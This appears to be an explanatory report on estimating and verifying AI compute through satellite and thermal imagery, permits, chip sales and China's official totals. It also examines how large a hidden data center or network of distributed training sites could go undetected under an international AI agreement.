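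| Building in Omaha | Opening date | IT power added (MW) | Compute added (H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 | 401,000 |

The fifth building would hold ten times as much compute as the first, but all of that difference comes from assumptions about the chips. If Google replaced the chips in the first building with new ones, that building's compute could rise severalfold without any change to its exterior.

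A recent revision shows how much these assumptions can change an estimate. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its figure for Huawei's data center in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, according to its *AI data centers updates*. It had assumed that the site contained about 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and it now assumes a mixture of four chip types in which almost half the chips are Nvidia H20s. The power estimate for Wuhu barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. Epoch AI also made a smaller cut to its figure for Huawei's Horinger campus.

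The owner of the chips may also be uncertain. In late October, Epoch AI named Meta as the likely owner of the chips at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, but marked the attribution as speculative. In the same revision, it changed which chips it expected at the site and reduced the site's projected compute from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e.

### How accurate the power estimates are

According to product specifications, a cooling unit's true capacity can be from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, and a still image does not show how fast the fans turn. In practice, Epoch AI has found smaller errors. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had some other reference value, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of it.

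This range probably makes the model look more accurate than it is. Some of the reference values are estimates, such as IT power calculated from a chip count. The largest error was also higher before the researchers adjusted the model, partly to fit the reference data. A fairer test would use sites that were not used in that adjustment.

Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is 71 to 140 megawatts. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300.

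A total for many sites can be more accurate than the estimate for any one of them. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.4 corresponds to a standard error of about 26 percent for one site and 8 percent for the sum of ten equal sites. But errors shared across sites do not cancel out. If Chinese cooling units worked differently from the products used to fit the model, the estimates for most Chinese sites would be wrong in the same direction.

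The worst known error came from misidentifying the equipment. The researchers applied their cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, but later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. They had reason to suspect the estimate because it was unrealistic for a building of that size. A similar mistake that inflated the estimate by only 30 or 40 percent might have seemed plausible.

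The model does not cover Amazon's standard data centers because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. One such building can still house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as newer chips use more power in the same space.

When cooling equipment isn't visible, other features can partly substitute for it. Guidi and colleagues used floor area to predict the power capacity of sites for which they had no figure. Such estimates can be wrong because a hall full of AI chips can draw far more power per square meter than one full of ordinary servers. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show the layout of the foundations, and thus how many rows of racks the builders planned for.

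Substations give another rough check on power capacity. The utility in Memphis had labeled a planned substation at Colossus as 150 megawatts on a public satellite image. A third substation was about the same size, so the analyst at the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. The utility's plans confirmed this. The comparison only worked because the utility had published the capacity of the planned substation.

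### Thermal images

Cooling equipment indicates how much power a site could use. Analysts can check whether the site is using any with infrared cameras, which record the heat that surfaces give off. SynMax flew a drone with such a camera over a data center in Vineland where rooftop cooling units were already installed. The units were uniformly cold, which an ordinary image would not have shown, so the company concluded that the site was not yet running.

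Thermal images have also contradicted an official statement. In spring 2025 an environmental group, the Southern Environmental Law Center, published aerial photographs of 35 gas turbines at xAI's site in Memphis. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Removes Gas Turbines From Memphis Data Center After Public Outcry* reports that the turbines could generate 422 megawatts. The city's mayor said only 15 were in use. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, points to thermal images in *The Guardian* that showed 33 turbines giving off heat. xAI later removed some, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. Thermal drone footage in Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* shows that the company was also running turbines in Southaven, Mississippi.

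The cameras in these cases flew on drones or aircraft, which a government can keep out of its airspace. Thermal satellites do not need permission, but most have very large pixels. *HeatMat* (2026) and *Optimizing Urban Critical Green Space Development Using Machine Learning* (2025), two studies of heat in cities, illustrate the limits of free data. The American Landsat satellites are fairly sharp but return rarely, while NASA's MODIS sensors cover the same place every day with much larger pixels. The exception is HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu put into commercial service on June 29, 2026, according to SatNews (2026):

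| Satellite or sensor | Size of a pixel | How often it can observe a site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MODIS | 250–1,000 m | About once a day |
| Landsat | 100 m | Every 16 days |
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | On request; up to 20 times a day with a planned fleet of ten or more satellites |

A data center with 10,000 H100s can fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters. That is a fifth of the area of one Landsat thermal pixel, so the building's heat would blend with that of its surroundings. In a HotSat-2 image, the building would cover about 160 pixels, and an analyst could tell the roof from the chillers.

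The service is still fragile. HotSat-1, the predecessor to HotSat-2, worked only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*. SatVu expects to take two to three years to launch its full fleet. Until then, a site's operator may be able to predict when the satellite will pass and reduce activity for a few minutes.

It is less certain whether heat can measure a data center's load. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu advertises that its images can reveal when a site starts up and which substations and chillers are active. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* describes one such image, of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. In *First light, real insight* (2026), SatVu reports imaging a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. These examples concern activity at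 a site rather than its load. SatVu also says a data center's heat signature shifts with its workload, but the company is selling the images, and its article does not compare them with metered electricity use.

Temperature alone is not enough to calculate a load. For a system that blows air over warm coils, the heat removed is roughly:

heat removed = air moved per second × heat capacity of air × rise in air temperature

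If the chips draw more power, the operator can speed up the fans and keep the air at almost the same temperature. A thermal camera might then record little change even though the load had doubled. Sun, wind and roof materials also affect the surface temperatures it records.

Researchers have made some progress in estimating heat from images of cooling towers, which nuclear facilities also use. *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues, 2009) found that temperatures read from thermal images need a correction of about 1 to 9 degrees Celsius, and that finding the correction requires knowledge of the tower and its surroundings. *Assessment of mechanical draft cooling tower thermal emissions from visual images* (Sobecki and colleagues, 2023) estimated towers' heat output from their visible vapor plumes, with an average error of 6 to 12 percent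 depending on the weather data. That would be accurate enough to help a verifier, but sites with air-cooled chillers do not have such plumes.

For now, thermal images are better suited to checking whether a site is switched off than to measuring its load. Data centers in Epoch AI's database typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. Distinguishing 60 from 80 percent would require a well-calibrated measurement, but an idle site's cooling equipment should be mostly cold.

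A warm patch on a free Landsat thermal image would be weak evidence of an unknown data center, because replacing fields with roofs and parking lots warms the surface even if no servers are running. One paper reported that land surface temperatures rose by 2°C on average after AI data centers opened, with effects up to 10 kilometers away, but the blogger Andy Masley argues that its method does not support that conclusion.

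### How much of the world's compute the database covers

Epoch AI compiles its database of AI data centers mostly from public information. When the database launched in November 2025, it had 13 American sites and covered about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in August 2026, and there are now 96, with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent, even though the world's stock had grown quickly since the launch.

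The database leaves out most facilities that opened before 2024, and its researchers look for the largest sites first, so many data centers below 100 megawatts are absent although nobody is hiding them. The missing 54 percent therefore does not measure hidden compute. Epoch AI also measures its coverage against a total estimated from chip sales, which widens the interval.

The method's coverage in a particular country also can't be inferred from the global figure of 46 percent. Most of the 96 sites are in the United States, with 36 in just five states. Coverage could be far below 46 percent in a country with few public records. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites outside the United States than inside it to make the database less skewed toward American sites.

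A verifier who compares satellite estimates with chip sales also risks counting the same evidence twice. Epoch AI bases its figures for the chips xAI owns on its analysis of xAI's data centers, and its figures for Amazon's chips partly on Amazon's sites. It avoids using the parts of these figures that come from data centers to infer the chips in the same companies' buildings.

### Permits and company statements

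Many of the American estimates would be much less certain without documents. For Omaha, the only document Epoch AI lists as a source is a draft air permit with details of the cooling towers. For other sites, the researchers used tax agreements, building plans and an annual report from the developer Crusoe that gave the power capacity and number of chips at Stargate Abilene. They concluded that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running at Colossus 2 partly because Elon Musk had said so online.

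These documents can narrow a data center's location from a county to an address, identify cooling equipment that analysts might otherwise confuse, and name the owner, whose purchases suggest the chip type. They also supply many of the reference values for testing the cooling model. In countries where such documents are secret, the factor of 1.4 is therefore probably too optimistic. Analysts there would also know less about future buildings, because images show only construction that has begun.

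The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images particularly useful for countries with little transparency, such as China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. There may be few other sources in these countries, but the images will also be harder to interpret. An agreement could reduce this problem by requiring governments to provide equipment lists and floor plans for declared sites. If inspectors checked these at a few sites, analysts could recalibrate the cooling model for local equipment and apply it to satellite images of the rest.

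## China's published compute totals tested against outside estimates

China's industry ministry already publishes a total for the country's AI compute every quarter, so outsiders can test a real claim without waiting for an agreement. According to Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, the total was 2,592 EFLOPS (exaflops) at the end of September 2026, 146 percent more than a year earlier. If the ministry means peak speed on 16-bit numbers, the conversion is:

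1 EFLOPS = 10^18 / (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1,010 H100e

2,592 EFLOPS ≈ 2.62 million H100e

### A series with breaks in it

The total covers what the ministry calls "intelligent" computing power, which comes from servers with AI chips. It excludes ordinary servers and supercomputers. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), the ministry put all of China's computing power at 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, including 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power. Three months later, the figure for intelligent computing power alone was 748 EFLOPS.

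The stock of chips cannot have grown eightfold in one winter, so the jump most likely reflects a change of number format. *算力经济发展研究报告(2025 年)* (2025), a report on the economics of computing power from the ministry's research academy, CAICT, labels the 748 figure as 16-bit, while older Chinese counts generally used 32-bit numbers. An H100 does 67 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed, so the new format could account for the whole jump.

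| End of | Intelligent compute (EFLOPS) | Growth in the quarter | Million H100e at 16-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 748 | | 0.76 |
| June 2025 | 788 | 5% | 0.80 |
| September 2025 | 1,054 (from the growth rate) | 34% | 1.06 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 51% | 1.61 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 18% | 1.90 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 16% | 2.21 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 19% | 2.62 |

Growth since the change has been uneven. The total doubled in the second half of 2025, even though legal imports had nearly stopped after April, when Nvidia could no longer sell its H20 chip to China. Earlier imports that took months to install and Huawei's rising chip sales may explain part of the increase, but the ministry probably also began counting facilities it had missed. In its September 2025 report, CAICT acknowledged that traditional government statistics could not keep up with the growth in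 computing power and that the true base figure had long been unclear.

A new national platform is supposed to fix this by registering each facility's computing power and racks. By the end of March 2026, it had connected facilities with 1,370 of the 1,880 EFLOPS, or 73 percent, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) describes the ministry's announcement in September that it could now monitor computing power nationwide. The article also reports the ministry's 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS, which will give officials who have to reach it more reason to count generously.

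### What the ministry counts

The ministry usually announces the total without defining it. CGTN labels the March 2026 figure as 16-bit, and later figures continue the same series. The figures cannot be 32-bit, because the December 2025 total of 1,590 EFLOPS would then equal about 24 million H100s, more than the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

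The most detailed public method is in CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022):

intelligent compute = sum over the last six years of (AI servers shipped × average speed of an AI server that year)

This method multiplies the number of servers by their speed without adjusting for how busy they are, so it measures peak speed. It also counts servers with any kind of accelerator, including FPGAs, chips that users can reconfigure after manufacture. Outside estimates mostly leave out FPGAs and older graphics processors. For 2021, the method gave China 104 EFLOPS of intelligent compute, converted to 32-bit speed, and 45 percent of the world's total, compared with 28 percent for the United States. According to Epoch AI, only about 10 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in China. Export controls explain some of that difference, but the method's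 broad definition of an AI server probably raised China's share in 2021.

The ministry's separate count covered the computing power of data centers instead of shipments. It put general and intelligent compute together at 140 EFLOPS for 2021, while CAICT's method gave 202. The two counts are easy to confuse. CAICT's 104 EFLOPS of intelligent compute for 2021 is higher than the ministry's 90 for 2024, although China had bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips in between. The current totals seem to continue the ministry's count of facilities.

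The national total almost certainly includes idle chips. The ministry put the utilization of computing facilities at 71.4 percent in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). This figure may not measure how hard the chips work, since a Beijing Municipal Government glossary defines data center utilization as the share of racks in use. On that definition, 28.6 percent of the racks are empty, and if facilities report the computing power they were designed for, the national total is too high by up to 40 percent. In *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025 年)* (2025), a report on AI computing facilities, CAICT notes that their load varies widely, especially at those built by local governments and state-backed companies.

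China's published compute totals probably exclude projects that have not been built. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) quotes a vice minister giving the June 2025 total alongside the number of racks "in use". Some local figures also separate built capacity from running capacity. CAICT reports that an AI data center in Pinghu, a city near Shanghai, has 49 EFLOPS built and 46 in operation.

### Counting the chips

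The best date for a comparison is the end of March 2026, when the official total was 1,882 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). By then Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C and 600,000 Ascend 910B chips, according to Epoch AI's estimates in Cottier and Bye (2026), *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. Cottier and Bye count a 910C as about 0.76 H100e. Estimates for the rest come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the article with Zakaria's smuggling estimate, and run to about the end of 2025:

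| Chips in China | Estimate (H100e) | 90 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 689,000 | |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 202,000 | |
| Other Chinese designers | 204,000 | |
| Legal imports from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Sum of the estimates | 2,007,000 | |
| Official total, converted at 16-bit speed | 1,901,000 | |

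The official total is 5 percent below the outside count. If the outside count excludes smuggled chips, the official total is 22 percent above it. Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, so operators may well have reported them to the ministry, but outsiders don't know how many they reported. The comparison therefore can't distinguish an official total that includes every smuggled chip from one that omits them all and exaggerates the rest by about a fifth.

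The outside estimates use 8-bit speeds, which makes little difference because most of these chips gain about as much speed from 8-bit numbers as the H100 does.

Other definitions matter much more. Nvidia, for instance, also advertises a doubled speed that applies only when software can skip half of the numbers. If operators reported that speed for their Nvidia chips, which make up nearly half of the outside count, the official total would be far too high. The table shows how many chips the 1,882 EFLOPS could represent:

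| Meaning of the official figure | Million H100e |
| --- | --- |
| 16-bit peak speed of installed chips | 1.90 |
| 8-bit peak speed | 0.95 |
| 16-bit peak speed, but with the doubled speed for imported chips | 1.31 |
| 16-bit peak speed, including the design capacity of empty racks | 1.36 |
| 16-bit speed that chips achieve at 50 percent utilization | 3.80 |

The gap is at most about 350,000 H100 equivalents, and any of the last four readings would change the result by more than that. The first reading has the best support, from CGTN's label and CAICT's method.

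The result also depends on which month's official total is used. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's chips start operating four months after they are sold. If the same holds for the others, most chips sold by the end of March would first appear in the official total for June or July. June's total of 2,185 EFLOPS equals 2.21 million H100e, which is 10 percent above the outside count instead of 5 percent below it.

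Other published estimates add little as checks on the official totals. According to Gu, a Chinese journalist, the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's intelligent compute at 725 EFLOPS in 2024, close to the ministry's 748 for March 2025. But CAICT has used IDC's shipment data in its own estimates, so the two figures may share a source. IDC and Inspur also forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for 2025. The total a vice minister announced for that year, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026), was 53 percent higher. A forecast from the start of a year can easily be wrong, so the difference is poor evidence of exaggeration.

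ChinaTalk's headline figure is 2.8 million H100e, and a companion article reached nearly the same number from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. ChinaTalk's figure includes about 1.03 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, which do not belong in a count of chips in China. Including them makes the official total for December 2025 seem to leave out more than 40 percent of China's compute. ChinaTalk considers the amount rented abroad the least certain of its estimates, with an interval from 600,000 to 1.8 million.

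### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, a development zone in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate how much compute the site holds, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the details for each building.

Builders began clearing the land in October 2023. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the north have far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left them out. Four buildings in the other two zones looked complete and had dense cooling equipment. Epoch AI's cooling model gave them a combined IT power capacity of 286 megawatts.

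Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation. An image from March 2026 seems to show water vapor above the cooling towers of the first building. In other images, the fans have colored "ghosts" because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each color. Cars were also parked outside one building. The fourth building showed no such signs, and a local announcement indicated that it was finished but not yet running in September. Epoch AI expects it to start in late December.

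| Date | Buildings running | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (estimate) | 4 | 216 | 104,000 |

The power in this table is lower than the cooling model's result because Epoch AI multiplied each building's capacity by 76 percent, the reported share of occupied racks in the Horinger zone. That figure is an average for the area, and Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier. If every rack were occupied, the three running buildings would have about 107,000 H100e. The estimate is also not fully independent, because satellite images can't show the racks and the occupancy rate presumably comes from the operators or local officials.

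Cottier and Bye also assumed which chips the buildings contained. Huawei's documents describe servers designed for training and running large AI models. From Huawei's estimated sales and the four-month delay, they inferred that the first building had both 910Bs and 910Cs and that the others had only 910Cs. On that basis, they estimated that about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs were in operation.

| Input | Basis |
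| --- | --- |
| Buildings, cooling towers and generators | Seen in images |
| Three buildings running | Inferred from vapor, moving fans and cars |
| 286 MW of IT power capacity | Calculated from the size and number of cooling units |
| 76 percent of racks occupied | Reported for the whole zone |
| Mixture of 910B and 910C chips | Assumed from sales estimates and a four-month delay |
| 0.76 H100e per 910C | Based on Huawei's disclosures |

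The 90 percent interval for the operating compute is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so the upper bound is almost four times the lower bound. A different kind of chip could change the estimate a lot, as it did at Huawei's Wuhu site. The same 170 megawatts could power about 117,000 H100s.

Cottier and Bye checked their result against Huawei's sales. Their estimate means that by August the campus had used about 11 percent of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March, which seems plausible for one of Huawei's largest sites. The check would have exposed an impossible result, such as a campus with more 910Cs than Huawei had made, but half or twice as many chips would also have passed. It cannot confirm the type of chip, because the assumption that the chips were 910Cs was based on the same sales estimates.

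### From one campus to the national total

Horinger's 81,000 H100e equal about 80 EFLOPS at 16-bit speed, or 3 percent of the official September total of 2,592 EFLOPS. In a broad search of China's main data center regions, Epoch AI found only two other sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If the compute in the official total exists, most of it must be in smaller data centers. That is possible, since SemiAnalysis mapped more than 1,000 facilities in China, but satellite images are less useful for small sites.

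The campus alone is not enough to test even the city's own claim. Lian (2026) reports that Hohhot passed 125 EFLOPS during the five-year plan that ended in 2025, and that 96 percent of that capacity was intelligent compute. If these are 16-bit figures, the claim equals about 121,000 H100e. Only one of Huawei's buildings was running at the end of 2025, with an estimated 19,000 H100e, so about 100,000 H100e would have to be in other data centers in the city. To check, an analyst would have to repeat the Horinger study at each of those data centers.

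Simple arithmetic can sometimes raise useful questions about a site without any images. CAICT describes the AI data center in Pinghu as having five clusters of the "ten-thousand-card" class. If each has exactly 10,000 chips, the site's 46 EFLOPS is 920 trillion operations per second per chip. That is close to an H100's 16-bit speed and well above a 910C's roughly 750 trillion. The site may have Nvidia chips similar to the H100, its clusters may have more than 10,000 chips, or its operator may have used a measure of speed that gives a higher figure. An inspector could settle the question by asking for a list of the chips.

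Electricity provides another rough test of the national total. The average official total in the first half of 2026 was about 1,130 EFLOPS higher than a year earlier, which equals 1.14 million H100e. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100e. The average PUE of Chinese data centers was 1.42 in mid-2025, according to Huanqiu. If the new chips use as much power as those at Horinger, and sites draw 50 to 70 percent of their maximum on average, the extra electricity over six months is:

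1.14 million × 2.1 kW × 1.42 × 4,344 hours × 0.5 to 0.7 ≈ 7 to 10 TWh

China's consumption by "internet data services" rose by about 15 TWh over the same period, which was enough to power the compute the ministry reported. But the increase would also fit half as much compute if ordinary servers used the rest of the electricity. If the official total grew partly because the ministry found older facilities, the new chips needed less electricity than this calculation suggests.

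The available evidence therefore neither confirms nor refutes the official totals. For the end of 2025, ChinaTalk's lowest values for domestic, imported and smuggled chips add up to 1.15 million H100e, and its highest to 3.0 million. The three values are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so the real uncertainty is somewhat smaller. The ministry could have published almost any total from 1,140 to 3,000 EFLOPS without clearly contradicting these estimates. Its published figure of 1,590 EFLOPS is the right order of magnitude, so a tenfold exaggeration is very unlikely, but an exaggeration of 20 or 30 percent could easily go undetected.

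Better Chinese data would narrow this range more than better satellite images would. The ministry's platform already has records for individual facilities. CGTN reports that more than 80 percent of the country's intelligent compute is in eight national hubs, and CAICT lists 13 data center clusters within those hubs. If China published the number and type of chips at each large site in those clusters, outsiders could compare the sites with satellite images and the total with chip sales. They would also no longer have to guess what the ministry means by an EFLOPS.

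## How large a hidden facility could go unnoticed

An error of 20 percent in China's September total would be more than 500,000 H100e. National figures could miss that many chips, but the chips would still have to be in buildings, and an outsider's chance of finding those buildings depends mostly on their size.

*How to Catch a GPU* examines how small a facility must be to escape detection. It divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding undeclared existing chips. The first two become more expensive as an agreement covers smaller facilities, but remain possible because inspectors already know about the chips and factories involved. Finding undeclared chips becomes nearly impossible below a certain size. However, if inspectors track all new production, they mainly have to search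 at the start of an agreement, since a hidden facility could not get more chips later.

### How the signs of a data center fade

The paper compares facilities of four sizes, assuming about one kilowatt per H100e. Its ratings in this table are for a facility that nobody is trying to hide:

| Size (H100e) | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Do satellite images reveal it? | Do electricity records reveal it? |
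| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Yes | Partly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | No | Partly |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor air-conditioning units | No | No |

The main visual clue is cooling equipment that looks too large for its building. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so they usually stand next to big buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. Since 10,000 H100s fit into about 2,000 square meters, a row of tall towers beside a building of that size would be unusual. It would not be unique, because 3 percent of a million small buildings is 30,000. An analyst would have to distinguish the small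 rooftop units on many of these buildings from the larger equipment that an AI site needs.

At 1,000 H100e, cooling equipment no longer helps identify a hidden facility, because hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same air-cooled chillers. A facility with 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and its cooling units look like those on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

Electricity records can help reveal a data center because its load stays high day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and bitcoin mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which is probably too low because it missed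 many in China. Inspectors could visit that many sites one by one. But there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, along with millions of other customers with similar loads.

*How to Catch a GPU* treats images and electricity records as independent, so a building that looks ordinary might still stand out by its power use. They are only partly independent, since a factory with a lot of cooling equipment probably also uses a lot of electricity. Other technical methods help less with a search. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions must be close to the building, which makes them impractical for searching a whole country, though they can confirm a suspicion. The heavy data traffic between chips in a training run normally stays inside the building.

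Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence among the methods that could expose hidden data centers, but they warn that the results depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. These methods also work less well for smaller sites, which need fewer staff and leave fewer documents.

### Measured limits and judged limits

Only one of these limits, the image classifier's, comes from a test. The largest data center the classifier missed was 3.2 megawatts, and it found every one above 10 megawatts. The sample contained none in between, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range, which is 3,200 to 10,000 H100e at one kilowatt per H100e. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that its figure of 10,000 H100e rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities.

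The test also measured recognition, which is easier than search. It used images of known places whose owners had not tried to disguise them. The paper has no measurements for facilities that a government actively conceals. It estimates that satellite images and electricity records would only partly work for detecting a hidden site of 100,000 H100e and would fail for one of 10,000. It concludes that nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

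Sales records limit how much compute could be hidden in total. The paper starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million H100e sold worldwide, of which 15.7 million can be traced to a known owner. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The paper expects that investigators could trace most of these too, which would leave roughly a million. That figure, also a judgment, is a loose upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, because a million chips without a known owner are unlikely to all belong to the same government.

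### Five thousand chips and a gigawatt

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings, partly because they think a state that already had the chips could probably hide a smaller facility of 5,000 AI chips. Such a cluster needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they doubt that this is enough to reveal it. The classifier's test neither supports nor contradicts them, because its sample had no data centers in the range that includes 6 megawatts.

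They also argue that buildings are the wrong target even when outsiders can see them. When they wrote in 2024, more than 80 percent of data center electricity went to work other than AI. If inspectors could enter every data center above 5 megawatts, they would mostly find ordinary servers, some of them running a government's classified networks, and would still have to look for AI chips. Chips are easier to track from the start because fewer than 20 factories are needed to make them.

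This approach is weak on chips that left the factory before anyone was tracking them. Scher and Thiergart propose finding those chips through declarations and inspections, which work only if the government declares them. A verifier therefore still has to look for buildings to find the existing stock, and Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and buildings.

Epoch AI takes a seemingly opposite view, that the largest AI data centers are hard to hide. A rack of Nvidia's recent chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical server rack, and the equipment that removes the heat has to stand outdoors. Construction also requires many workers. Stargate Abilene had about 3,000 on site in July 2025, and they worked for several organizations, which makes it difficult to vet them all. Epoch AI therefore thinks comparisons with the secret Manhattan Project are misleading.

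The two views are compatible because they concern different sizes. Abilene's planned 1.2 gigawatts are 200 times the power of a cluster with 5,000 H100s. The uncertainty is mainly about sites between these sizes, which draw tens of megawatts. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* describes one such site, with an estimated 88,000 H100 equivalents and 82 megawatts of IT power. Analysts saw colored streaks on the cooling fans of one building, the same clue they used at Horinger, and inferred that the building was running. But CoreWeave, an American cloud company, was not hiding the site, and the estimate also drew on permits and public statements. Epoch AI told 404 Media that even in the United States, some data centers are so obscure that no news story, rumor or database mentions them, and that those below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute.

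### Training spread over many sites

A government that cannot hide 100,000 chips in one place might hide 5,000 in each of 20 places. Whether that would be useful depends on distributed training, in which several data centers train one model together. In the usual method, each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data. The sites then exchange the changes they have calculated, average them, and continue from the same updated model.

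The exchange of changes is the bottleneck. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a full set of changes in 16-bit numbers is 1.6 trillion bits. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, a typical home connection uploads about 60 million bits per second, so one exchange would take over seven hours. A link between data centers can carry 25 billion bits per second, which shortens the exchange to about a minute. Researchers have also found ways to exchange changes less often.

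Developers already split training across sites on a limited scale. Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centers, and Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* cites this as evidence that distance is becoming less of an obstacle. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt sites first. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run two years later would need about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, half of what Microsoft's Fairwater should eventually hold, so companies would have little need to split it.

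Companies' preference for one large site is weak evidence of how a violator would build. Companies choose a single site because it is simpler and probably cheaper, but a government breaking an agreement would accept extra costs to avoid discovery. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a training run split over 20 sites might cost 30 percent more than one at a single site, which a state could easily afford. The 30 percent figure is illustrative, and they expect but cannot show that distributed training will work well at this scale.

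Splitting the chips also gives outsiders more chances to find some of them. If each site has the same independent chance of discovery, then:

chance of finding at least one site = 1 − (1 − chance per site)^(number of sites)

If each of 20 hidden sites has an independent 5 percent chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one is 64 percent. If each has a 1 percent chance, it is 18 percent. Independence is a strong assumption, because one informant might know about all 20 sites, or one method of concealment might protect them all. Finding one site doesn't automatically lead inspectors to the other 19.

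A violator could go further and use thousands of clusters, each too small to require registration. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes this as a loophole in the institute's original draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues. The draft already prohibited networks of small clusters, but the owner of any one cluster could have denied being part of a network. MIRI simulated how well such a network could train a model and, based on the results, added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, to the definition of a covered cluster. The change would nearly double a violator's costs and require five times as many clusters. These figures extrapolate from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried.

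Under the new rule, training a leading model this way would take tens of thousands of clusters, and technicians would have to visit every one. Even if each cluster had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being discovered, the formula above gives a 63 percent chance of finding at least one among 10,000. MIRI concludes that such an operation is very unlikely to stay secret. Its argument is much weaker for 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, because far fewer people would have to keep quiet. Sites of intermediate size are probably the hardest to detect, since each is small enough to look ordinary and there are few enough of them to manage in secret.

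### More compute from the same power

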